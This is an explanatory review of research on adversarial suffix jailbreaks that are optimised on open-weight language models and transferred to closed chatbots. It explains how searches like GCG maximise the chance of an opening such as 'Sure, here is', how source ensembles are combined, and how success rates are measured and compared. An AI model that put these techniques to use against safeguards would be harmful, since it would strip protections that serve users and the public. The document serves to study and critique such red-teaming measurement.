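# Estimating how vulnerable deployed language models remain from attacks transferred from open models

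## What is a transferred attack supposed to measure?

A large language model learns to write by predicting text, mostly scraped from the web, including material that developers don't want it to reproduce. Developers therefore train it further. In the usual method, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. One result is that the model usually refuses when a user asks plainly for something dangerous. Refusal training makes harmful answers less likely, but it does not necessarily remove the model's ability to produce them.

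An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens (the word fragments a model reads), found by automatic search, that an attacker appends to a request to make the model comply instead of refusing. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) optimised such suffixes on small, freely available models, then sent them to commercial chatbots whose internals they could not inspect. Some of the chatbots complied. Researchers have since used the success rate of transferred suffixes to gauge residual vulnerability, meaning the harmful compliance that attacks can still obtain from a system after its safety training and defences. Whether the rate is a valid gauge depends first on how it is defined.

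### Attacking a model one cannot see

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models. Others keep the weights private and sell access to their closed models through a website or a programming interface. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can calculate how a small change to the input would shift the output, while an attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read replies. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search method of Zou and colleagues, needs the calculation that white-box access allows, so nobody outside the company can run it on a closed model. An outsider instead runs it on a substitute model, hoping the resulting attack will also work on the closed one.

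Transferred attacks have a history in image recognition. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues observed in 2013 that an image that fools one network often fools another, even one trained on different data. This is called transfer, and it soon became a method of attack. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), 800 queries to each of two commercial classifiers were enough to train a substitute that imitated its answers. Adversarial examples made on the substitutes then caused Amazon's classifier to err on 96.19% of inputs and Google's on 88.94%.

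Those substitutes were trained to imitate their targets. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) says that an attacker who trains a substitute this way can raise the transfer rate with more effort, whereas one who builds a model independently relies partly on luck. Suffix attacks on chatbots are usually closer to the second case. The attacker optimises a suffix on existing open-weight models (the source models) and sends it to the target without further adjustment. Some attackers use several source models at once, a method also found in image research, in the expectation that whatever fools all of them will fool an unfamiliar model too. Zou and colleagues did this with up to four. Even so, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) puts the share of image examples that transfer anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the source model, the target and the data. A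 transfer rate therefore describes a pairing of source and target, not the target alone.

### Ten requests

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests that a target answers harmfully under attack, according to a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another model. Suppose a researcher has ten harmful requests, numbered 1 to 10, and three suffixes, and collects one response per request under each condition. The results below are invented.

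| Condition | Requests answered harmfully | ASR | ΔASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 1 | 10% | – |
| Suffix A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% | +30 points |
| Suffix B | 3, 5 | 20% | +10 points |
| Suffix C | none | 0% | −10 points |
| At least one of A, B and C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% | see below |

ΔASR is the ASR with the suffix minus the ASR without it. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, report it because ASR alone does not show whether an attack had any effect. The target answered request 1, for example, without any attack. They set negative values to zero, which hides cases where an attack lowers the ASR, so suffix C would count as having no effect in their averages. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, compute the same difference, which they call the Resilience Gap, but keep negative values. They tested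 a range of published attack types on eight open-weight systems. The overall rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points, but three of the eight systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Perhaps those systems recognised the attacks or could not make sense of the altered prompts, or the automated judge misread the answers; the data do not distinguish between these explanations.

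The bottom row of the table is an any-success rate, the share of requests for which at least one of several suffixes or responses succeeds. Here it is 50%, while the best single suffix succeeds on 40% of requests and the three suffixes average 20%. Comparing it with the 10% in the top row is not a fair comparison, because the attacker gets three attempts at each request, while each request was tried only once without an attack.

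Repeating a request can be enough to get a harmful response, without any attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) took 160 requests from an earlier study and sent each one, unaltered, fifty times to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model, with the randomness of its answers set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was counted as harmful. The earlier study, which asked once per request and used a different judge, reported 31%. Many of the requests were mild, which helps explain why even the single-attempt figure is so high. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests gave an apparent success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, and 50% when the language model Qwen3 graded the answers. If an attack counts as successful when any of several attempts works, its success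 rate needs to be compared with the rate for unaltered requests over the same number of attempts.

### The quantity behind the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues borrow the distinction between an estimate and an estimand from statistics. An ASR is an estimate, the result of one experiment. It should correspond to an estimand, the real-world quantity the experiment is meant to measure. Two estimates are worth comparing only if their estimands are comparable.

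For suffix attacks, the estimand can be built from q(s,p), the probability that the deployed system complies harmfully with request p when suffix s follows it. This is a probability because most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same chatbot may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Compliance counts as harmful if it actually meets some explicit standard, which a real judge only approximates. Researchers then have to choose a population of requests to average over and decide how to treat the suffixes, for which there are at least three reasonable options.

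One can average over suffixes as well. A search such as GCG makes random choices along the way, so running it again yields a different suffix, and the procedure as a whole defines a distribution of suffixes. The average rate is the mean of q(s,p) over requests and over that distribution:

average rate = E[q(s,p)]

It is the success an attacker should expect from one run of the search and one attempt per request.

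One can instead give the attacker k suffixes, s₁ to sₖ, and count a request as lost if any of them works. If the responses are independent once the suffixes and the request are fixed, this gives

any-success rate = E[1 − (1 − q(s₁,p)) × … × (1 − q(sₖ,p))]

Or one can ask about the most damaging suffix that exists, whether or not any search would find it:

worst case = E[maxₛ q(s,p)]

The maximum is over every string up to some length, a finite set but far too large to try in full, and the best suffix may differ from request to request. Zou and colleagues point out that, in theory, no change to the text of a prompt should justify harmful content, so every suffix counts. The same would not hold for images, because an attacker who alters a picture enough has changed what it depicts, and the classifier's new answer may then be right.

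The three quantities can differ widely for the same system, and each can correctly be reported as its vulnerability. In a hypothetical system that treats all requests alike, the search produces a suffix with q = 0.02 nine times in ten and one with q = 0.80 one time in ten. The average rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.098, or about 10%. An attacker who runs the search five times and tries each suffix once per request can expect an any-success rate of 1 − 0.902⁵, or about 40%. If the most effective string has q = 0.95 but the search never reaches it, the worst case is 95%.

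In a second invented system, every suffix has q = 0.098. Its average rate is again about 10% and its any-success rate for five suffixes is again about 40%, but its worst case is about 10%. The average rate therefore cannot distinguish the two systems. The any-success rate is higher than the worst case here because it allows five attempts per request, while the worst case allows one attempt with the best suffix. The success rates of transferred suffixes give a lower bound on the worst case, subject to sampling error, but no upper bound. There is also a theoretical reason to expect the average rate and the worst case to diverge as training improves. Wolf and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that any training which weakens an unwanted behaviour without removing it leaves the model open to adversarial prompts, and Zou and colleagues regard their results as consistent with this. If the conjecture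 holds, better refusal training could push the average rate close to zero and leave the worst case high.

Researchers have confused these quantities. Huang and colleagues, in a study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for GCG run directly on the same model. They tested GCG with one response per request, but for their own attack they generated 392 responses per request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising. If a model answers a request harmfully 1% of the time, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, so the comparison is weak evidence of which attack is better.

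The results of Zou and colleagues on commercial models need similar care, although the paper does state how it obtained each figure. One row of their results gives the success rate for the better of two suffixes optimised on versions of Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot. Another gives the rate for a single suffix optimised on a larger group of models. The "Ensemble" row counts a success if any of four strings works, and one of those strings is the other three joined together. The researchers also turned randomness off for the GPT and Claude models, but for Google's PaLM-2 they drew eight responses and counted a success if any of them complied. PaLM-2's 66% in the "Ensemble" row therefore allows for several strings and several responses to each, while GPT-4's 46.9% allows only for several strings. These differences don't make the figures wrong, but they mean that ranking the companies by them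 compares different quantities.

### The model or the whole system

The definition of q(s,p) refers to the deployed system, which for a commercial chatbot is rarely just a model. The company adds a system prompt, a standing instruction that the user does not see, and may also add input and output filters, patches against known attacks, and account monitoring. Together these form the defence stack. An attack can fail because the model refuses or because another part of the system blocks the request or the reply.

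A bare model's probability of harmful compliance can differ greatly from the system's. Suppose that a model complies 60% of the time under some suffix, and that an output filter catches 95% of the harmful answers. The system's q is then 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. An unfiltered model that complies 3% of the time has the same q. The two products are equally safe against this suffix for a member of the public, but they are very different for someone who wants to know whether refusal training works, or what would happen if the filter failed or the weights leaked.

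Both quantities are worth estimating, but published rates often don't make clear which one they measure. Zou and colleagues describe their attack as working on the public interfaces of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, but they list success rates by model name. They cite the very low rate for Claude 2 when they ask whether alignment is making newer models more robust, then note that an apparent content filter may have lowered their success on Claude. The filter appeared in the chat interface but not in the API, so "Claude 2" could mean at least two systems with the same weights and different values of q.

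Chouldechova and colleagues address this in their notation by counting the system prompt and decoding settings as part of the system under test, so a change in either makes a new system. The MLCommons benchmark can test a bare model or a product with guardrails, and Maple and colleagues expect the products with guardrails to resist better. Their first full release nevertheless covers only open-weight models, partly because the terms of service of closed models may forbid adversarial testing and partly to avoid sharing the test prompts with other companies. Meade and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but put the results in an appendix and drew few conclusions from them, because OpenAI might have patched the models against adversarial suffixes without telling anyone and because they knew nothing about the filters and system prompts in use.

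## How is one suffix optimised on several open models?

GCG reduces the loss, a number that falls as the source model becomes more likely to comply. Zou and colleagues scored only the opening of the reply, an affirmative sentence that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is" followed by the thing the user asked for. They found that a model that begins this way tends to go on to comply. The sentence repeats the request because a suffix could otherwise make "Sure" more likely by changing the subject to something harmless. They rejected scoring one complete harmful answer because a model can comply in many different words, and an answer to one request can't be reused for another.

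For a request p, a suffix s and an opening that consists of the tokens y₁ to yₕ, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the opening:

L(s) = −log P(y₁, …, yₕ | p, s)

An opening's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If an opening has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36 and its loss, using natural logarithms, is about 1.02. An opening that the model is certain to give has a loss of zero.

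The loss that GCG minimises is a stand-in for q(s,p), the probability defined earlier, which concerns the whole reply. Its formula contains no term for harm. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) treats the gap between this loss and real success as a central difficulty. In one of the paper's transcripts, Llama 2 begins with "Sure" and declines within the same sentence.

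### Shortlist first, then test

An attacker can fool an image classifier by adjusting every pixel slightly in whichever direction helps, but a text suffix can only be changed by swapping whole tokens. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Even replacing just one of the 20 tokens gives 640,000 options, and checking each one means running the model.

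A model converts each token into a list of numbers that can vary smoothly. Zou and colleagues found it easy to attack a model by adjusting these numbers directly. But the adjusted lists usually don't match any real token, and a public chatbot accepts only text.

GCG uses the model's gradient to shortlist replacements for the tokens in the suffix. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if the input shifted slightly towards another token, and one calculation yields this rate for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the suffix. But replacing a token is a much larger change, for which this rate can be badly wrong. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) gives this as the reason for a second stage, in which GCG runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted replacements and computes their true losses.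 In the 2023 experiments, GCG shortlisted 256 tokens for each of 20 positions, then drew 512 of the 5,120 possible replacements at random, tested them and kept the best.

A toy example with invented numbers shows one step. The vocabulary has six words (apple, green, lamp, river, seven and soon), the request is for a riddle, and the two-word suffix is currently "lamp lamp". With this suffix, the model has a 10% probability of opening its reply with "Sure, here is a riddle", which gives a loss of 2.30. The program uses the gradient to shortlist two replacements for each position and has time to test three of the four.

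| Candidate suffix | Loss estimated from the gradient | Drawn for testing? | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| river lamp | 1.40 | yes | 2.50 |
| seven lamp | 1.90 | yes | 1.61 |
| lamp soon | 1.60 | yes | 1.90 |
| lamp apple | 1.70 | no | 1.20 (never computed) |

The candidate with the best estimate is actually worse than the current suffix. The program moves to "seven lamp", which doubles the probability of the opening to 20%. "Lamp apple" would have tripled it, but it wasn't drawn. The next step computes new gradients from "seven lamp", so a different draw would have changed the rest of the search. The published algorithm also takes the best candidate it has tested even if the current suffix is better, so the loss can go up between steps.

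The optimiser samples candidates at random at every step, and its seed determines which ones it draws. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) obtained 100 distinct suffixes for each of 100 requests by changing only the seed.

The search also depends on its starting string, because a different start gives different gradients from the first step onwards. Zou and colleagues illustrate their method with a row of exclamation marks and call their starting point arbitrary. *ADAPT* (2026) uses the same search for a harmless purpose, finding text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model, and describes the search as beginning from a random string.

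The measured success rate depends on the search method as well as the model. Zou and colleagues used several methods to search for a single suffix against Llama 2 7B Chat, and tested each method's suffix on 100 new requests. GCG's suffix succeeded on 84% of them. AutoPrompt, an older method that considers replacements at only one position per step, reached 35%, and two other methods scored 0% and 1%. Someone using only those last two methods would have concluded that Llama 2 was almost immune to suffixes.

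GCG's gradient seems to matter less than one might expect. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces only the gradient, using a prediction that takes less computation, on the grounds that the true loss still determines which token replacement is chosen. RAILS, a method by Nurlanov and colleagues, uses no gradient. It swaps tokens at random and tests the results, so it needs only the model's output probabilities. With the same number of evaluations and the same suffix length, the basic version of RAILS succeeded on 42% (±4 points) of requests to Llama 2, and GCG on 45% (±5 points).

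### Adding up requests and models

A suffix that works for one request may be useless for another. To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues took 25 training requests, gave each its own affirmative opening, and searched for one suffix with a low total loss. They capped the size of each request's gradient before summing them, and added a new request only once the current suffix worked on the earlier ones. The choice of requests is another source of variation, since a different 25 would have changed the search. On Llama 2, the resulting suffix succeeded on 88% of the training requests and 84% of new ones, so it had not merely adapted to the training set.

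A suffix optimised for one request often works on some others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) tested 1,200 suffixes, each optimised for a single request on the small open model Gemma 2 2B, against 741 requests. Most worked on at least 2% of the requests, though the share varied widely. Training on several requests can still help with transfer. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), where the attack text tries to divert an AI agent from its task, suffixes optimised for a single task on the open model Qwen3-4B succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.9% of the time, compared with 7.7% for universal suffixes.

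Attacking a source ensemble adds a second sum, over models m as well as requests p:

total loss = Σₘ Σₚ Lₘ,ₚ(s)

Because the search minimises the sum of the losses, it can choose a suffix that works moderately well on every model over one that works much better on a single model. Suppose that one suffix has a loss of 0.2 on the first model and 3.0 on the second, so it gets the opening 82% of the time from the first and 5% from the second. Another suffix has a loss of 1.4 on both models and gets the opening about 25% of the time from each. The search chooses the second suffix because its total loss is 2.8, compared with 3.2 for the first.

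Adding the gradients was easy in 2023 because the source models shared a tokeniser, the procedure that cuts text into tokens. A gradient has one number per vocabulary entry, so two models' gradients can be added only if each entry is the same token in both. Vicuna and Guanaco, the two chatbots in the four-model run, descend from Meta's LLaMA and use its vocabulary. Alibaba's Qwen has a vocabulary of 151,643 entries, which includes only 60% of Llama 2's tokens.

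This convenience also narrowed the evidence, because the four models were two chatbots in two sizes each, all from one parent family. An attacker learns less about an unfamiliar model from four related models than from four unrelated ones. RAILS avoids this restriction by proposing each change as text, which every source model splits with its own tokeniser before returning a loss. The program then adds the losses, giving more weight to models that have not yet complied.

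### When a lower loss makes a worse probe

Zou and colleagues ran their search for 500 steps and kept the suffix with the lowest loss. In the four-model run, the loss fell steeply for the first half and then flattened out, while success on black-box models rose during the first half and declined during the second. They read this as possible overfitting, meaning that the later steps exploited details peculiar to the source models. They say that stopping earlier would in some cases have raised the transfer rates, so the published rates are not the highest their search could have achieved. However, the curve comes from a single run, and the peak might fall elsewhere with another seed.

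*Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) reports a similar result for images, where a single-step attack transfers better than one that takes four or more steps, although the longer attack fools its source model every time. In a related result, Nurlanov and colleagues found that longer suffixes did better on the source model but worse on GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

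Even on the source model, the lowest loss is a poor guide to which suffix will work. The basic version of RAILS chose suffixes by loss alone and scored 42% on Llama 2. The full version scored 80%. It adds a stricter loss, uses a classifier to check the replies to suffixes from the whole search, and sends up to 20 suffixes per request. Removing the stricter loss lowers the score by three points and removing the extra attempts lowers it by two, so most of the gain must come from the change in how suffixes are chosen.

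A low transfer rate may therefore mean only that the researcher sent a badly chosen suffix. The researcher can address this by trying suffixes from many stages of the search. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) reports that sending every prompt the search produced raised transfer significantly over sending just one. But that rate counts a success if any of the many attempts works, so it needs a baseline with the same number of attempts. If the researcher instead uses the target's replies to decide where to stop the search, the attack is no longer purely a transferred one.

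### Does a more varied ensemble give a better estimate?

The strongest evidence for optimising on varied models comes from Nurlanov and colleagues' results for GPT-4 Turbo. Suffixes optimised on Vicuna and Qwen together succeeded on 12.2% of requests, compared with 22.0% when Llama 3 was added. They conclude that attacking models with different tokenisers is the key driver of transfer, although their full results are less consistent.

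| Source models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Qwen | 78.0% | 12.2% | 34.1% |
| Vicuna, Qwen, Llama 2 | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Vicuna, Qwen, Llama 3 | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

Adding Llama 3 raised the attack success rate on GPT-4 but lowered it by 17 points on GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use the same tokeniser, so tokenisers alone can't explain the difference. Adding Llama 2 didn't change the rate on GPT-4 but raised it by half on Gemini.

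These percentages appear to be based on only 41 requests. Nurlanov and colleagues don't state how many they used, but all 27 percentages in their breakdown of transfer results match whole numbers of successes out of 41. They took their requests from *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark with a validation set for tuning an attack and a separate test set for the final score. The HarmBench paper lists 40 standard requests in the validation set, while *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) lists 41, with 159 in the test set. The transfer results therefore probably come from the validation set.

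If so, the rise from 12.2% to 22.0% is from 5 successes to 9, with 95% confidence intervals of about 5% to 26% and 12% to 37%. Both ensembles presumably faced the same requests, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than these overlapping intervals suggest, but not by enough to establish a real improvement. The evidence for one would be strongest if all five earlier successes recurred and four new ones joined them. Even then, if the two ensembles were equally good, all four differences would point the same way one time in eight. Successes on GPT-3.5 fell from 32 to 25, so anyone who credits the gain on GPT-4 should take this loss at least as seriously.

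The summary of these results also mixes ensembles. The 82.9% on GPT-3.5 and the 51.2% on Gemini come from the ensemble with Llama 2, but the 22.0% on GPT-4 comes from the one with Llama 3. No single set of source models achieved all three. The ensemble with Llama 2 reached 12.2% on GPT-4, below the 19.5% that the same summary gives for transferred GCG suffixes. Picking the best ensemble for each target after seeing the results favours rates that are high by chance, and with 41 requests chance can add several percentage points.

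In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) report a much larger effect on GPT-4o. They tested generators, which are models trained on successful suffixes to write new ones quickly. For each of 100 requests, they sent 100 suffixes and counted a success if any drew a harmful reply. An existing generator, AmpleGCG-Plus, succeeded on 1% of requests when its training suffixes came only from Llama 2, and on 22% when they also came from Vicuna and Guanaco. The confidence intervals, 0.2% to 5.4% and 15.0% to 31.1%, are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A researcher with only the first result would have thought GPT-4o was barely vulnerable to this attack.

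It is less clear that variety caused the difference. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, so it may have helped because it resembles OpenAI's models, regardless of which other models were used. SALSA, the new generator, reached 45% after training on 1,686 suffixes from Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Rajput and Subramanyam credit the three model families, but 1,274 of the suffixes came from Gemma and only 113 from Llama, and they did not test other proportions. To separate the generator's effect from that of its training data, they also tested suffixes taken directly from the collection, which reached 32%. The gap between 32% and 45% is suggestive, but with 100 requests it falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p is about 0.06 in a standard test that treats the two samples as independent).

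Each suffix in SALSA's collection came from a search on one model, so the collection is also not a source ensemble in the sense used here, and no suffix had to be a compromise between models. Pooling the suffixes helps because one of the hundred may happen to work on the target. Individually, they are weak. On Llama 2 13B, SALSA succeeded on 5% of requests with one suffix each and on 96% with a hundred. If all requests to GPT-4o were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the 45% success rate on that model would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt.

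Other experiments suggest that the choice of source models matters more than their number. *NeuronFuzz* (2026) optimises templates that wrap around a request. Adding a third source model brought no improvement, even with the limit on optimisation steps raised from 200 to 500. The signals from the three models conflicted, and success rates on the targets were 29%, 31% and 14%. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) studies models that read both images and text. Increasing the number of source models from one to two and then to eight raised transfer almost to the maximum, but the sources were near copies of the target. One target, trained in two stages, resisted even the attacks optimised on all eight.

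A more varied ensemble can improve the estimate by finding more successes, which raises the lower bound on the worst case. It does not bring the average success rate closer to a true value, because the average is over the suffixes that a particular procedure produces, and a new ensemble is a new procedure. None of these studies offers a way to tell, without testing the target, whether an ensemble is varied enough or similar enough to the target. The suffixes from Qwen3-4B, a single small model, succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The suffixes behind the 1% success rate on GPT-4o also came from one small model.

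## How often have transferred suffixes worked on closed models?

Published success rates on closed models range from 0% to 90%. The experiments differ in their source models, requests, judges and attacks, and rates for GPT-4o alone range from 0% to 76%. The newest closed models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are near the bottom of the overall range, but given these differences, that may not mean newer models are more resistant.

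### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues tested three suffixes on 388 harmful requests that they had not used in the search. Two of the suffixes came from runs on Vicuna 7B and 13B that differed only in random seed. The third came from a run that added Guanaco 7B and 13B. The targets were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (both March 2023 versions), Google's PaLM-2, and Anthropic's Claude Instant 1 (listed as Claude-1) and Claude 2. They counted a response as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt at the task, and a person had to judge some cases.

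| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Claude-2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
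| At least one of these four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The baseline matters most for GPT-4, which answered 8.0% of the requests without an attack. The better Vicuna suffix therefore has a ΔASR of 26.5 points on GPT-4 and 32.5 on GPT-3.5, even though its raw success rates on the two models are almost identical. A plain English instruction to start with "Sure, here's" raised GPT-4's rate to 13.1%, so about five of the 26.5 points could be gained without searching for a suffix.

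With Guanaco added to the source models, the success rate on Claude-1 rose from 2.6% to 37.6% (from 10 requests to 146), while the rate on GPT-4 fell from 34.5% to 29.1%. The Vicuna row had the advantage of a second suffix, which makes the rise on Claude-1 more impressive and might explain some of the fall on GPT-4. But only one run included Guanaco, so it is impossible to tell how much of either change came from the extra models and how much from the random seed.

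Joining the suffixes together greatly raised the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4. Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4 often failed to interpret the longer string and responded with a request for clarification. Such a response counts as a failed attack, just as a refusal does, so the lower rate doesn't show that GPT-4 had become better at refusing.

Claude 2 was the most resistant model. The attack worked on only 8 of the 388 requests, even with four strings to choose from. The paper prints an example of Claude 2 complying with a harmful request, but Zou and colleagues got that answer by first drawing the chatbot into a hand-written word game, so the transferred suffix did not produce it alone. A member of the team also spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then succeeded. Both results are rightly absent from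 the table, because in each case a person was adjusting the attack to the target.

The paper's text gives different headline figures from its table. The introduction reports success rates of "up to 84%" on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could suggest that GPT-4 complied almost twice as often as in the table's best result for it. A later passage gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, while the table gives 86.6% and 46.9%. The GPT-4 gap is 26 requests, which another round of testing or scoring could explain. The number of source models also varies, with two in the abstract, three in the introduction and four in the description of the experiment. The table is the safer source because it includes baselines and explains how each row was obtained.

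### One suffix from Llama 3

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, reported far higher rates on newer models, including 76% on GPT-4o and 48% on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. (These are not the Huang and colleagues who generated 392 responses per request.) Their attack, IRIS, changes the loss that the search minimises and works with more than one search method.

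They used one source model, Llama 3 8B, and ran a separate search for each of 50 requests from AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' benchmark, producing 50 suffixes. They kept the suffix that worked on most of those requests and sent it once with each of 50 new requests. They used Llama Guard 2, an open-weight safety classifier from Meta, to identify harmful responses.

The attack on GPT-4o was purely a transferred one only if the researchers picked the best suffix without using GPT-4o's answers. In an earlier experiment on open models, they picked it separately for each pair of source and target, using the target's own answers. Doing the same with GPT-4o would have taken 2,500 responses. By their count, the single-suffix test took 50 responses per target, which implies that they chose the suffix without consulting the target, although their formula for the choice does not specify the model.

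| Attack, optimised on Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GCG with IRIS | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| AutoDAN with IRIS | 90% | 52% | 76% | 86% |

Unlike GCG, AutoDAN starts from a prompt that a person wrote to get around a model's refusals, and then evolves it. The 76% and 48% success rates both come from the AutoDAN version of IRIS, so they are partly due to the human-written prompt. On GPT-4o, AutoDAN alone succeeded on 28 of the 50 requests, and IRIS added ten more. The comparable figure for a string found entirely by automatic search, also on GPT-4o, is 22%.

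The poor results for ordinary GCG are weak evidence about the targets. On the source model, Llama 3, only 2% of GCG's suffixes worked on the request they were optimised for, and the best of the 50 worked on 18% of all the requests. In the 2023 experiments on a single source model, a universal GCG suffix worked on 98% of new requests to Vicuna 7B. A suffix that barely works on its source model is unlikely to work elsewhere, so the drop on GPT-4 from about 30% in 2023 to 0% here may be due as much to Llama 3 as to GPT-4.

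The rates are also imprecise because each is based on 50 requests. The 95% confidence interval is about 63% to 86% for GPT-4o and 35% to 61% for o1-preview. The rates for the other two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, were 54% and 66%. When Huang and colleagues sent all 50 suffixes and counted a success if any worked, the rates for the three reasoning models rose to between 78% and 88%. Fifty ordinary GCG suffixes, scored the same way, reached 70% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but stayed at 2% on GPT-4o.

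A second test shows how much the results depend on the requests and the judge. Huang and colleagues sent their existing suffixes with the 200 requests in HarmBench and used that benchmark's own judge.

| Target | 50 AdvBench requests | 200 HarmBench requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 56% |
| o1-mini | 54% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 52% | 26% |

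GPT-4's rate halved, while GPT-3.5's barely changed. Both the requests and the judge were different this time, so we can't tell from the data which was responsible.

Huang and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds. IRIS sometimes draws out harmful answers in code or a foreign language, and they found that automated judges missed harmful answers two to three times as often for IRIS as for older attacks. That is a fair reason to expect undercounting, but judges can also label harmless answers as harmful. Their main results for closed models don't include the rate of harmful answers without an attack, so they don't give a ΔASR either.

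### Back to Vicuna

Two papers from 2026 again used Vicuna 7B as the only source model, and they contrast sharply with IRIS. In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised a universal suffix on 25 requests and compared it with an ordinary GCG suffix on four closed models. They screened the responses with a list of refusal phrases, then with GPT-4 Turbo, and had people confirm those that remained.

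| Attack, optimised on Vicuna 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| TAO-Attack | 82% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

The test set was the full set of requests, including the 25 used in the search. Xu and colleagues do not give its size alongside these results, but every rate is an even percentage, which fits a set of 50. If that is right, half of the test requests had already been used in the search, and the 8% on GPT-4 Turbo is four successes. The improvement on GPT-3.5, from 15 successes to 41, is too large to be chance. On the other three models, the two attacks differ by one to four successes, too few to show that either transfers better.

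Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SlotGCG*, ran a larger test with the same 388 requests as in 2023 and somewhat newer targets. Their method spreads the optimised tokens through the request instead of putting them all at the end, so its output isn't strictly a suffix. They applied it to four versions of GCG and also tested each version in its ordinary suffix form. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the suffix and the second for the spread-out tokens.

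| Version of GCG | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Vicuna 7B (source) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 3.1%, 50.8% | 0.0%, 1.8% | 1.3%, 2.1% | 0.0%, 3.6% | 70.1%, 63.4% |
| AttnGCG | 25.5%, 43.0% | 0.5%, 1.6% | 0.3%, 0.0% | 0.3%, 0.0% | 64.4%, 76.8% |
| I-GCG | 12.9%, 40.5% | 0.0%, 0.8% | 0.0%, 0.8% | 0.5%, 0.3% | 81.2%, 79.9% |
| GCG-Hij | 37.9%, 41.5% | 0.0%, 0.3% | 0.0%, 4.1% | 1.6%, 6.7% | 63.7%, 61.3% |

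Of these rates, 24 are for the three newer closed models. Eight of those are zero, and the highest is 6.7% (26 of 388 requests). A zero here is stronger evidence of a low rate than a zero in the test by Xu and colleagues, because no successes in 388 attempts puts the true rate for that one suffix below about 1%, while no successes in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

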